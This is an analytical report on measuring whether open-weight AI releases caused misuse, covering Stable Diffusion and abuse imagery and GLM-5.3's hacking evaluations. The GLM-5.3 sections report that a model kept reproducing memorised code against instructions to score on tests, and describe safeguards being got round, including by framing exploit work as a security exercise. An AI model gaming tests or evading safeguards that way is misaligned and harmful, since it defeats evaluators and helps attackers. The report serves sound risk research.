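The estimate depends on whether the analyst compares growth in absolute numbers or in percentages. Cheque fraud grew by 20 percent. If message scams had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from 1,000 to 1,200 rather than 1,400, which leaves only 200 scams to explain. The analyst should choose between the two calculations before seeing the figures.

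The method assumes that both kinds of fraud would have followed the same trend without the release. An analyst can check whether the trends matched in earlier years, but a new security feature on cheques could still make them diverge in the month of the release. Fraudsters might also switch from cheques to messages. Each switch lowers one count and raises the other, so subtracting one change from the other counts the switch twice.

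This comparison also doesn't clearly separate the effect of an open release from the effect of AI in general, because a better closed model would help with messages too. It would be more useful to compare two harms that the new model assists equally well, only one of which closed models usually refuse to help with. If the harm that closed models refuse to help with rises faster than the other after the weights are released, openness is a more likely explanation. This inference fails if criminals find a new way around the closed models' safeguards in the same month.

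Staggered releases provide another comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own service in October 2026, and Moonshot published the weights in November. If misuse had risen in October, the published weights could not have caused it. If the rise had begun only in November, they would be a more plausible cause. But the gap is only a month, and criminals who started with the hosted service might have needed that long to learn how to use the model.

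Some people also get a model later than others for practical reasons. If a developer publishes a very large model in March and someone compresses it for ordinary computers in June, criminals with cheap equipment have to wait three months. An analyst could compare their crimes over those months with crimes by well-equipped groups. This works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, and if the criminals with cheap equipment didn't rent computers or use a third-party service that ran the large model.

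A developer may delay releasing a model's weights until software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can find. Comparing this release with an earlier, undelayed one would then measure the benefit of the repairs as well as the effect of the model.

Withdrawing a model can also provide evidence. Three criminal services stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, so they depended on those models. To show that the models had added to fraud, an analyst would also need to find that fraud fell and stayed lower after the services' customers had time to find other tools.

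The method assumes that a withdrawal removes access, so deleting a website's copy of an open-weight model is a much weaker test. Continued misuse after the deletion is almost no evidence about what would have happened if the developer had never released the model.

Adoption records, which TeamT5's logs may contain, are more promising because they let an analyst compare groups that have begun using a model with groups that have not yet adopted it. The comparison is valid only if groups do not adopt the model because they are about to expand. If a group's attacks start rising before it adopts the model, that assumption is probably wrong. Even a sound result might show only that the model helps the groups that chose it. To estimate the effect of the release, the analyst would also need to know what those groups would have used if it had not been released.

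### Evidence from a single case

The best evidence that a release contributed to a particular incident would show that the offender failed with the older tools and then succeeded because of what the new model produced. An experimental trial or a national crime rate can't establish what caused a single incident.

A seized device can contain much of this history. If the weights are still on it, an investigator can identify the exact version by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. The file's dates help show whether the offender had it before the crime, though people can alter dates and copying a file may change them. Saved conversations can show which step the offender used the model for. Without them, the device may prove only that the offender had the model.

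Recovered code can show whether the model's work reached the victim. If an unusual function in the malware also appears in the offender's conversation with the model, the model probably wrote it. But the offender may have written it first and asked the model to check it, so investigators also need to establish the order of events.

Failed attempts before the release are particularly valuable evidence because they help show what would have happened without it. Suppose a hacker spends three weeks failing to write an exploit with an older open-weight model, then downloads a new one and has a working exploit the same evening. The release is then a likely but-for cause of that exploit. This is less likely if the hacker also read a new article about the flaw that afternoon, or had been getting steadily closer. Some people learn enough from their failures that they would have succeeded on the next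 attempt with the old model.

Investigators can test this by giving the hacker's requests to the older model again. The test is more practical with open weights, because the old model is still available in its original form, whereas a company may have changed or retired a closed one.

A replay needs many attempts, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the new model solves the problem in 18 attempts out of 20 and the older one in 3 out of 20. The gap looks decisive, but a hacker willing to try the older model ten times would have a good chance of success:

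$$1-0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

The probability that the release was necessary would then be only about 20 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the hacker could recognise a correct answer. If the older model keeps making the same mistake, ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

Offenders' accounts can fill gaps in the files, especially about what they would have done without the model. But an offender may blame the model to seem less responsible, or may protect a source of income by denying that they used it. Honest people can also misjudge whether AI made a difference. In Hong's trial, people without the models became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that AI had helped.

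Anthropic's September 2026 system card has a similar problem. In a tabletop exercise on protecting crops, seven of nine participants rated the task as impossible without the model. All five teams had the model, so that opinion could not be checked against a team without it. An offender's statement that "I couldn't have done it without this model" is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to look for failed attempts.

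### Committing to a test beforehand

A prediction made before an attack is harder to adjust than an explanation made afterward, when it is easy to find a release that seems to fit. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before their trial began, and a separate group of experts forecast the result. According to METR's author, the surprising null result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. Without the forecasts, some of them might have said they had expected it all along.

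Researchers can still change a study's plan after registering it. Hong's team lowered one success threshold after the study ended because the original was impractical, but did so before learning which participants had used the models. The paper reports the change, so readers can judge it.

Researchers have begun to do something similar for attacks that have not happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published through Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur, whether through hacking or with biological or chemical weapons.

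The list was written before any attack, so its predictions can't have been chosen to fit one. This makes it more useful than an explanation written afterwards, but it is still a limited test of causation. A first attack happens only once, so a correct prediction may be lucky, and if there is no attack, the predictions remain untested. Even a correct prediction of how an attack happens doesn't show what would have happened without a particular release.

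A prediction about a release's effect on misuse would need to compare the new model with earlier ones. For example, a critic could predict on release day that within six months investigators will find at least three break-ins in which this model wrote the working exploit, and that the best earlier open-weight model will fail to reproduce any of the three in 50 attempts. A defender of the release could predict the opposite. They would have to agree on who counts the cases, since a lack of reported cases might only mean that nobody looked.

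### From weakest to strongest

The table ranks kinds of evidence that a release added to misuse. The order is approximate, because a careful study of a lower-ranked kind can be better evidence than a careless study of a higher-ranked kind.

| Evidence | What it can support | Common way to be misled |
|---|---|---|
| A harm came to light after the release | The timing may fit | The harm began earlier, or had another cause |
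| Many downloads or high test scores | People could have misused the model | Nobody knows how many did |
| The offender says the model was necessary | A reason to investigate further | The offender is lying or mistaken |
| Files or code identify the model | Someone used it in the crime | Another tool would have worked |
| A trial finds uplift over web search | AI of this kind helps people | Earlier models helped just as much |
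| Harms that the model can assist rise faster than others | The release may have raised the overall rate | Another model or event caused the difference |
| Records show failure with older tools, then success with the new model, and a replay agrees | The release was probably necessary in this case | The offender was about to succeed anyway |
| A large trial finds uplift over the best earlier open-weight model | The release increased what people can do | Volunteers differ from criminals |
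| Such a trial, crime data and several well-documented cases all agree | The release added to misuse | All three share a mistake, such as the wrong baseline |

The records and replay are better evidence about a single incident than any trial, but the trial is more useful for deciding on future releases.

### What to record after an incident

Much of this evidence disappears quickly, as people delete files and companies retire models. An investigator should record:

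- what the harm was, who suffered it, and when the preparation, the attack and the discovery took place;
- the exact model and version, including any derivative and its base model, with the file's digital fingerprint if there is one;
- whether the offender ran the weights privately, used a third party's service or used the developer's own, with the address of any service;
- when the offender first obtained the model and first used it for this crime;
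- which steps the model performed, which steps a person performed, and whether the model's output was part of the successful attack;
- the full requests and answers, including refusals, errors and settings, so that someone else can replay them;
- every other model and tool the offender had or tried, and what happened with each;
- what the offender could do before the release, including earlier crimes and failed attempts;
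- the best open-weight and closed models available on the day of the attack, with a stored copy of the open ones;
- how the investigator knows each of these facts, with "unknown" wherever the evidence does not settle the matter.

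## Image generators and sexual abuse imagery

When someone uses an image generator to make a sexual image of a child, or of an adult who has not consented, the model's output is itself the harmful material. In a hack, the model usually contributes one step among many, and investigators can argue about whether that step mattered. This is one reason the case against open releases is stronger for abuse imagery than for any other kind of misuse. Most of the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that turn written descriptions into pictures.

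### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

The London company Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with version 1.4 of the weights. Version 1.5 followed in October and version 2.0 in November. In *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet*, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported that some users quickly learned to make nude images with the new model, often of celebrities without their consent.

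Runway, a New York company, published version 1.5, though people often attribute all three versions to Stability AI. Stability AI paid for the computing power, but a spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company had neither released nor maintained that version (*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, 2024).

The versions also differed in what they could easily produce. Stability AI left explicit content out of the training data for version 2.0, and TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images* reported that users of dark-web forums found it harder to misuse. But Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that people kept using the early models after developers released versions with more controls.

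### What investigators counted

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) is an early report on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit. It found that in June 2023, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse files in a sample of online communities devoted to child abuse. About 66 percent of the AI images looked photorealistic. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reported that photorealistic AI images had remained at around 1 percent of the files, while the share of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen to 82.8 percent.

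The 1 percent figure does not mean that the harm was small. The communities already shared so many photographs that thousands of new images could leave the percentage almost unchanged. Artificial images also take up the time of investigators trying to find real children, and some depict children who have already been abused.

In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, published a more detailed count in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*. The report covers all 20,254 AI-generated images that IWF researchers identified on one dark-web forum that September. IWF set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, and twelve analysts assessed the other 11,108 in a total of 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic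 enough to count as "pseudo-photographs", and 416 were cartoons, drawings or similar.

The forum had sections for AI images, and people who post such material often label it as AI-generated, which helped analysts recognise the images as artificial. Analysts also knew the common visual faults of AI images, though one said they would struggle to tell some from photographs. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts used to mention an overly polished look as a sign, but in 2025 they found it no longer applied. Later counts may therefore miss more of the realistic images.

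IWF acknowledged that its snapshot covered a single forum and that a few regular contributors had posted large batches. The number of criminal images also depends on the law. According to Pfefferkorn, an artificial image is probably protected speech in the United States unless it is obscene, depicts an identifiable child, or came from a model whose training data included real abuse images. Whether an image is criminal can therefore depend on which model made it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found real abuse images in the dataset that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on.

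IWF's later figures use different units. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives combined totals for images and videos. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may contain many files. The most recent figures, in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), are for images alone.

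| Period | What IWF counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Criminal AI images on one forum | 2,978 |
| 2024 | Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 |
| 2025 | Reports containing realistic AI material | 491 |
| 2024 | Realistic AI videos | 13 |
| 2025 | Realistic AI videos | 3,443 |
| 2025 | Realistic AI images and videos | 8,029 |
| 2025 | AI images | 4,512 |
| First half of 2026 | AI images | 6,310 |

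Between 2024 and 2025, reports rose by 154 percent and the number of videos rose more than 260-fold, but the total number of files rose by only 14 percent. The 14 percent rise implies a 2024 total of about 7,040 files, nearly all of them still images. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves about 4,590 still images. If IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images it found fell by about a third in 2025, before rising sharply in 2026.

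None of these changes measures the effect of a particular release. The early versions of Stable Diffusion make still images, so the surge in videos needs another explanation. IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* reported in 2024 that free, open-source software appeared to be behind many of the face-swapped videos its analysts had seen, but that was before the surge. The totals also depend on where analysts look. In 2023 IWF wrote that it could find more AI images by searching the places where they were common, but that this would leave less time for photographs of real abuse.

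Reports from victims have limits too. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports are valuable because they come from people who were harmed, but ordinary editing software may have produced some of the images.

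### Models made to depict particular people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models instead of images. They collected the public records of every model its maker tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image generators. People downloaded these 34,439 models 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. The makers had further trained most of them to depict a specific real person.

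Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in any usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A total of 2,804 users had uploaded such models. About half had uploaded only one, and one user had uploaded 975.

These figures don't show how many sexual images anyone made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not see what people did with the models they downloaded. About 14.5 percent of the models carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1 percent carried "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to leave such tags off. The study found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children, which Civitai also banned. The study is therefore evidence about the abuse of adults, and it would be a mistake to add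 its 34,439 models to IWF's findings.

In a second part of the study, the researchers examined 15,349 models whose names identified them as versions of Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open-weight generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

| Base model | Models examined | Made to depict a real person | Civitai downloads of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,049 |
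| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

Flux had been available for only about five months, yet its deepfake versions had nearly as many downloads as those of Stable Diffusion. Uploads of "Celebrity" models also jumped in the month Flux was released, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux had made deepfakes easier to produce. Civitai's growth could explain part of the rise in uploads, but it is a less convincing explanation for the change in what people made with Flux. By December 2024, 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons on the site were made to depict real people.

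Flux could still have replaced Stable Diffusion for some makers without adding much to the total. To check, a researcher could count the new deepfake models built on each base model every month. If uploads based on Stable Diffusion fell by as many as those based on Flux rose, the release of Flux mainly changed which tool people used.

### Why the early premises are firmer here

In most cybercrime cases, it is hard to establish which model the attacker used or how they got access to it. Both are easier to establish with abuse imagery. Models on Civitai are usually labeled with their base model, because they only work with a compatible one. Forum users discuss their software openly, and they have less reason to lie about it than someone selling a criminal chatbot. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that unfiltered older versions of Stable Diffusion were "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for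 making explicit images of children. Over a year later, Thorn found that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular tools for making such images in the dark-web communities it studied.

This evidence shows what a community mostly used, but not what made a particular image. IWF's remit did not allow it to test the models that offenders shared in 2023. The UK government has since moved to let designated bodies, including IWF, test AI models. Such tests can show whether a model can produce abuse imagery, but linking a model to one image will usually still require the offender's computer.

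The evidence that offenders used released weights is also good. IWF found people sharing modified models, and in just over 100 posts on one forum, users claimed to offer models for producing abuse images. People would normally need the weights to modify and share a model. One forum user, whose views IWF considered typical, listed security and being able to work on one's own device among the advantages of AI.

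Private modification matters to the harm because it lets offenders produce new images of a particular child. The base model may contain no information about that child, and a company that saw someone modifying a model for this purpose on its servers could stop and report it. IWF found many images of known abuse victims, and its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, described a "massive demand" for more images of children abused years earlier. As with retrained language models, both the developer who published the base model and the person who modified it can be but-for causes of these images.

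The timing also fits. The first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's launch, and IWF's analysts saw their first AI-generated abuse images in the spring of 2023. This order of events would be weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI and other companies were launching image generators in the same period, but it is much stronger when combined with the direct evidence that offenders were using Stable Diffusion.

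### Compared with what?

Before Stable Diffusion, people made fake nudes with Photoshop and, later, sexual deepfakes with software that put one person's face on another's body in a video. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) acknowledges this history but calls the arrival of open image generators a "significant step-change" that let people misuse AI whether or not they had technical skills.

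How much Stable Diffusion's release added depends on the kind of image. Someone who wanted to put a celebrity's face in an existing pornographic video could already do so, so the release added little there. But a face swap needs an existing picture or video to alter, so the release probably added much more to the production of new scenes, especially in large numbers. Hawkins and colleagues cite a report that sexually explicit deepfakes increased by 87 percent from 2022 to 2023. That is consistent with a large effect, but without the earlier trend, it doesn't show that the release caused the increase.

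An analyst must also decide which release to remove from the counterfactual. Version 1.5 has the most evidence against it. According to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database, Thiel found that other versions could also produce explicit images but that 1.5 was the most problematic. Yet version 1.4 was already public and closely related to it. If Runway had never published 1.5, most of the people who modified it could probably have modified 1.4 instead. An analyst who removes only 1.5 may therefore find a small effect, even though removing both would have a large one.

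Version 2.0 helps separate the effect of openness from the effect of how a developer builds a model. Its weights were as open as those of 1.5, but forum users complained that it was harder to misuse, which suggests that the choice of training data mattered. The safer release could not undo the earlier one, because offenders kept using the older weights.

Thorn considers a related counterfactual, in which Stable Diffusion's developers had published the model but first cleaned its training data and followed other good practices. It thinks the benefit would have been limited unless the hobbyists who later modified the model had done the same, since the versions most popular with offenders had received further training on adult pornography. This doesn't imply that withholding the model would also have had a limited effect, because the hobbyists would then have had no weights to modify.

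Another developer would probably have published a capable image generator eventually. Flux arrived two years after Stable Diffusion, but its date is a poor guide to what would have happened, because the founders of Black Forest Labs had helped to create Stable Diffusion. Suppose that a comparable open model would have appeared one year later, and that offenders would have made 80 percent of the criminal images on IWF's forum only with such a model. If the forum's rate in September 2023 had held steady for that year, the earlier release would account for

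$$2{,}978 \times 0.8 \times 12 \approx 28{,}600$$

criminal images on that forum alone. The 80 percent and the one-year delay are invented, and the monthly rate was surely not constant. But the calculation shows that bringing an ability forward by a year can do a lot of damage. The images also remain in circulation after the year is over, and the children they depict would not necessarily have become victims later.

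Publishing the early Stable Diffusion weights very probably increased the amount of sexual abuse imagery. The evidence is much weaker for version 1.5 alone, and it doesn't support a precise estimate of either effect.

### The removal of version 1.5

On 29 August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face. *IEEE Spectrum* had been asking the companies involved why the model was still available, and its article called the removal a "major triumph" that seemed to be a response to those questions. Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn thinks the campaign probably prompted the decision but notes that nobody has confirmed this. As with model releases, the timing fits but doesn't establish the cause.

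Runway's removal of version 1.5 from Hugging Face almost certainly had no measurable effect on abuse. People had downloaded the model there more than six million times in the previous month. Those who already had the weights could keep using them, and newcomers could get them from Civitai, which continued to host the model and hundreds of derivatives. Hawkins and colleagues found that by around January 2025 version 1.5 was again receiving over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, evidently from other copies.

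The fall from six million to three million downloads is weak evidence of success, because download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, and some users had probably moved to newer models.

A rough calculation shows how small the effect on offenders would have been. Suppose that in a given month 20 percent of the people making abuse images were newcomers who still needed the weights, that 10 percent of these gave up when they found Runway's page empty, and that half of those who gave up did not turn to another model. All three figures are invented. If everyone made the same number of images, the removal would have reduced the total by

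$$0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.01$$

or 1 percent. On IWF's forum, that would have been about 30 of the 2,978 criminal images. Because offenders post in batches, the monthly total varies far more than this by chance. If a typical batch contained 50 criminal images, the 2,978 would have come from about 60 batches, and random variation in the number of batches alone would change the total by around 13 percent from month to month.

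Flux came out in the same month, which makes the comparison even harder. Anyone who compared Civitai uploads before and after August 2024 would find more deepfake models afterward, and could absurdly conclude that removing version 1.5 had encouraged people to make them. The removal is therefore nearly useless as a natural experiment.

Thorn argues that platforms should not distribute a model whose training data included images of real abuse, because those images have shaped the model's weights and everything it generates. That would be a reason to take the model down even if every offender already had a copy, so Thorn's case does not depend on a measurable drop.

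### Taylor Swift and Grok

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X. Reporters traced them to Microsoft's Designer, which ran on DALL-E 3, a closed model from OpenAI. If they were right, the release of Stable Diffusion had nothing to do with those images. Three months earlier, Sexton had cited DALL-E as a closed model that seemed more successful at blocking misuse. He was talking about abuse images of children, and a filter may stop those but let through a sexual image of an adult celebrity.

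Later that year, the *IEEE Spectrum* article mentioned Swift as a target of "undressing" services, many of which ran on open-weight generators, probably including Stable Diffusion, and so depended on released weights. The January images traced to Designer did not depend on released weights, but a reader could easily assume that they came from the same source.

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. They used xAI's own hosted service, which did not depend on published weights. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

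Both cases show that an analyst can't assume a closed model would have refused. Let $q$ be the probability that someone who made an image with an open-weight model would otherwise have made a similar one with a hosted service. If there were no other alternatives, the probability that the open release was necessary for that image would be

$$PN = 1 - q$$

If hosted services would have produced half of the images anyway, the release was necessary for only half of them. For a sexualised picture of an adult celebrity, $q$ may have been quite high while Designer's filters were easy to get round, or while Grok accepted such requests. It was probably much lower for someone who wanted to keep making images of one abused child in secret, since a hosted service can keep logs.

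The value of $q$ also changes over time. Grok's behaviour in January 2026 is weak evidence of what an offender could have done without Stable Diffusion in September 2023. It is much more relevant to an open-weight image generator published in 2026, which may add less to what offenders can already do, because a popular hosted service has been producing similar pictures.

The later cases involved different images, so evidence that some people used Microsoft's or xAI's services doesn't change what Thorn and IWF found about the software that others had been using on their own computers. Microsoft tightened Designer's filters after the Swift images spread, and xAI restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026. Either change could reduce misuse of the service immediately, though people might still find ways around it. Neither Runway nor Stability AI could add such restrictions to the copies of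 Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

Hosted services make the IWF's more recent totals harder to interpret. The IWF reported that AI abuse material took "new forms" in 2025, including on AI companion sites, where people chat with invented characters. Such a site might run a closed model, an open-weight one or both. An analyst who attributed all 8,029 images and videos from that year to open releases would be assuming which models made them.

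## A full test: GLM-5.3 and the software attacks of autumn 2026

The case against the early versions of Stable Diffusion is strong because investigators watched offenders share and modify the weights. The evidence of misuse is much weaker for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in late summer 2026. Several organisations have measured its hacking ability in detail, but by early December no confirmed attack using it had become widely known. People still linked it to a run of alarming software flaws in October because it had been released shortly before.

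People who blame the release for that autumn's attacks may mean that GLM-5.3 helped people find the flaws, or that it helped people break into systems. Most of what happened in October is relevant only to the first claim.

### When the weights came out

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Only selected security partners had access at first, and the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would keep the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But ordinary customers could use the model before the weights came out, through an API or subscriptions from $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity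 Gains*.

The exact day of the release is uncertain. Two weeks from the announcement would be 28 August. The weights were not yet out on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post on a company blog. By 6 September they were on Hugging Face, where the page with Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month. The uncertainty doesn't matter for an attack in October, but to establish whether the weights were out before an attack on 27 August, an investigator would need the dated record of uploads that Hugging Face keeps for each model.

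A model called Ox Alpha had become popular on hosting platforms before anyone had confirmed who made it. Z.ai then revealed that it was the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash and published its weights, apparently while still withholding the full model's weights. So a claim that attackers "had GLM-5.3's weights" in mid-August could be true of Flash but false of the full model, which was the one people were worried about.

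The release of GLM-5.3 could not have caused the July attack on Taiwan's government, which came more than a month before the model was announced. Axios mentioned the attack in its article about the launch, reporting that researchers had found "open-source AI agents" behind it. That phrase doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, since open-source agent software can also run a closed one.

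### What the tests found

In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's testers at CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The UK's AISI had given GLM-5.2 the same rating in July. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which concluded that the model could build complete working exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. It also found that simple methods got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards.

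Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a cheaper rival is unsafe. But its finding about ability is credible because testers who sell no rival model reached similar conclusions. Its finding about safeguards matters mainly for the hosted service because people who run a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, as NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, noted in July about GLM-5.2.

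Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly published a misleading result. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that in the institute's first run of ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test based on Chrome's software, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute corrected three settings in the test software, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, scored 5.22.

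GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one, and GLM-5.2 in none. The institute had reported on 2 October, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month by then. The institute published its revised finding on 30 October.

These scores don't measure attacks on real browsers, because the institute tested one component without the other protections around it. Some of the flaws may also have been in the model's training data.

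Irregular tested something closer to a whole attack by running the official weights through 13 multi-stage scenarios on simulated networks. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is generous, because a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

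The "cheating" in Pogorelec's headline comes from different tests, in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and the model kept reproducing such code after the researchers told it not to. This is a good reason to doubt some scores for finding flaws, but it doesn't justify dismissing the three completed attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) distinguishes between the two findings.

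The most realistic experiment came from Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model had only the information available on each version's release date. The attacks let a web page read files from a visitor's computer. Each took less than 48 hours to produce and cost about $1,000 in computing.

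The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, or about $17,000 for each version, though that includes building a safe offline environment that a criminal wouldn't need. It spent about as much again on Chrome, without success. The six successes out of six are also less robust than they sound, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one further unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it.

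| Tester | Connection with Z.ai | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Developer | ExploitBench, three attempts pooled | About 8.7 of 16 |
| CAISI | None; US government | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 of 16 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None | ExploitBench, one attempt | 8.34 of 16 |
| Fasano and colleagues | Work for a competitor | Getting round safeguards | Succeeded 64–100% of the time |
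| Irregular | None; security company | 13 simulated multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once |
| Ament and colleagues | None; research group | Current browsers | Six of six Firefox versions, no Chrome |

Together, the results show that GLM-5.3 could contribute to serious attacks in autumn 2026. How much its release added depends on what attackers already had.

### What the release added to earlier models

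GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Every improvement came from further training. By Z.ai's own figures, that training improved some skills much more than others. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 for GLM-5.2, 80.0 for Kimi K3 and 83.3 for an August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3.

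If these tests are any guide, the release added little to people's existing ability to find flaws with open-weight models, but a lot to their ability to turn flaws into attacks. A wave of newly discovered flaws is therefore poor evidence of the release's effect.

A third test, ExploitGym, allows a rough estimate of how often GLM-5.3 would have been necessary. Z.ai gave each model 869 exploit-writing tasks, and GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours. Suppose it can do everything that a weaker alternative can. The share of its successes that the alternative would not have matched is then

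$$1-\frac{\text{tasks the alternative completes}}{130}$$

| What the attacker uses if the weights stay private | Tasks completed | Share of successes that needed the release |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, if it never refused | 120 | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own service | 130 | 0% |

The developer reported these figures, which are based on one attempt at each task, and real attackers choose easier targets than those in a benchmark. Someone could also complete more tasks by using GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 together than by using either alone. Even so, the table shows that the answer depends mostly on whether attackers would have used a hosted service instead.

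Epoch's experiment makes the bottom row hard to dismiss. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 through APIs, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.ai's. They had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Somebody could apparently have done the same thing with a Z.ai account if the weights had never been released, although the experiment is usually described as a test of what open weights allow. For an attacker of this kind, the advantage of having the weights was avoiding logs and the risk that Z.ai would close the account or tighten its rules.

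That freedom helps some attackers more than others. Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a private model could help criminal groups with many parts of their work at once. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing the model that month. If Saxe was right, attackers could get this privacy before GLM-5.3, which added only greater skill at writing exploits.

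The release could also have made a difference for only a limited time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Epoch thought that model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. If Moonshot would have kept to the same schedule anyway, GLM-5.3 gave attackers this level of ability in open weights about ten weeks earlier than they would otherwise have had it, a period that includes all of September and October.

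### The October disclosures

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Both companies have also published open-weight models, so the auditors may not have used closed ones. But neither company made GLM-5.3, so its release can't be credited with the discovery.

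PHP2Shell was one of several disclosures that led people to call the month "Black October". Lambert also mentions a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. Anyone blaming GLM-5.3 for the whole wave would have to show that its users found a large share of the flaws, and the annual count makes that unlikely.

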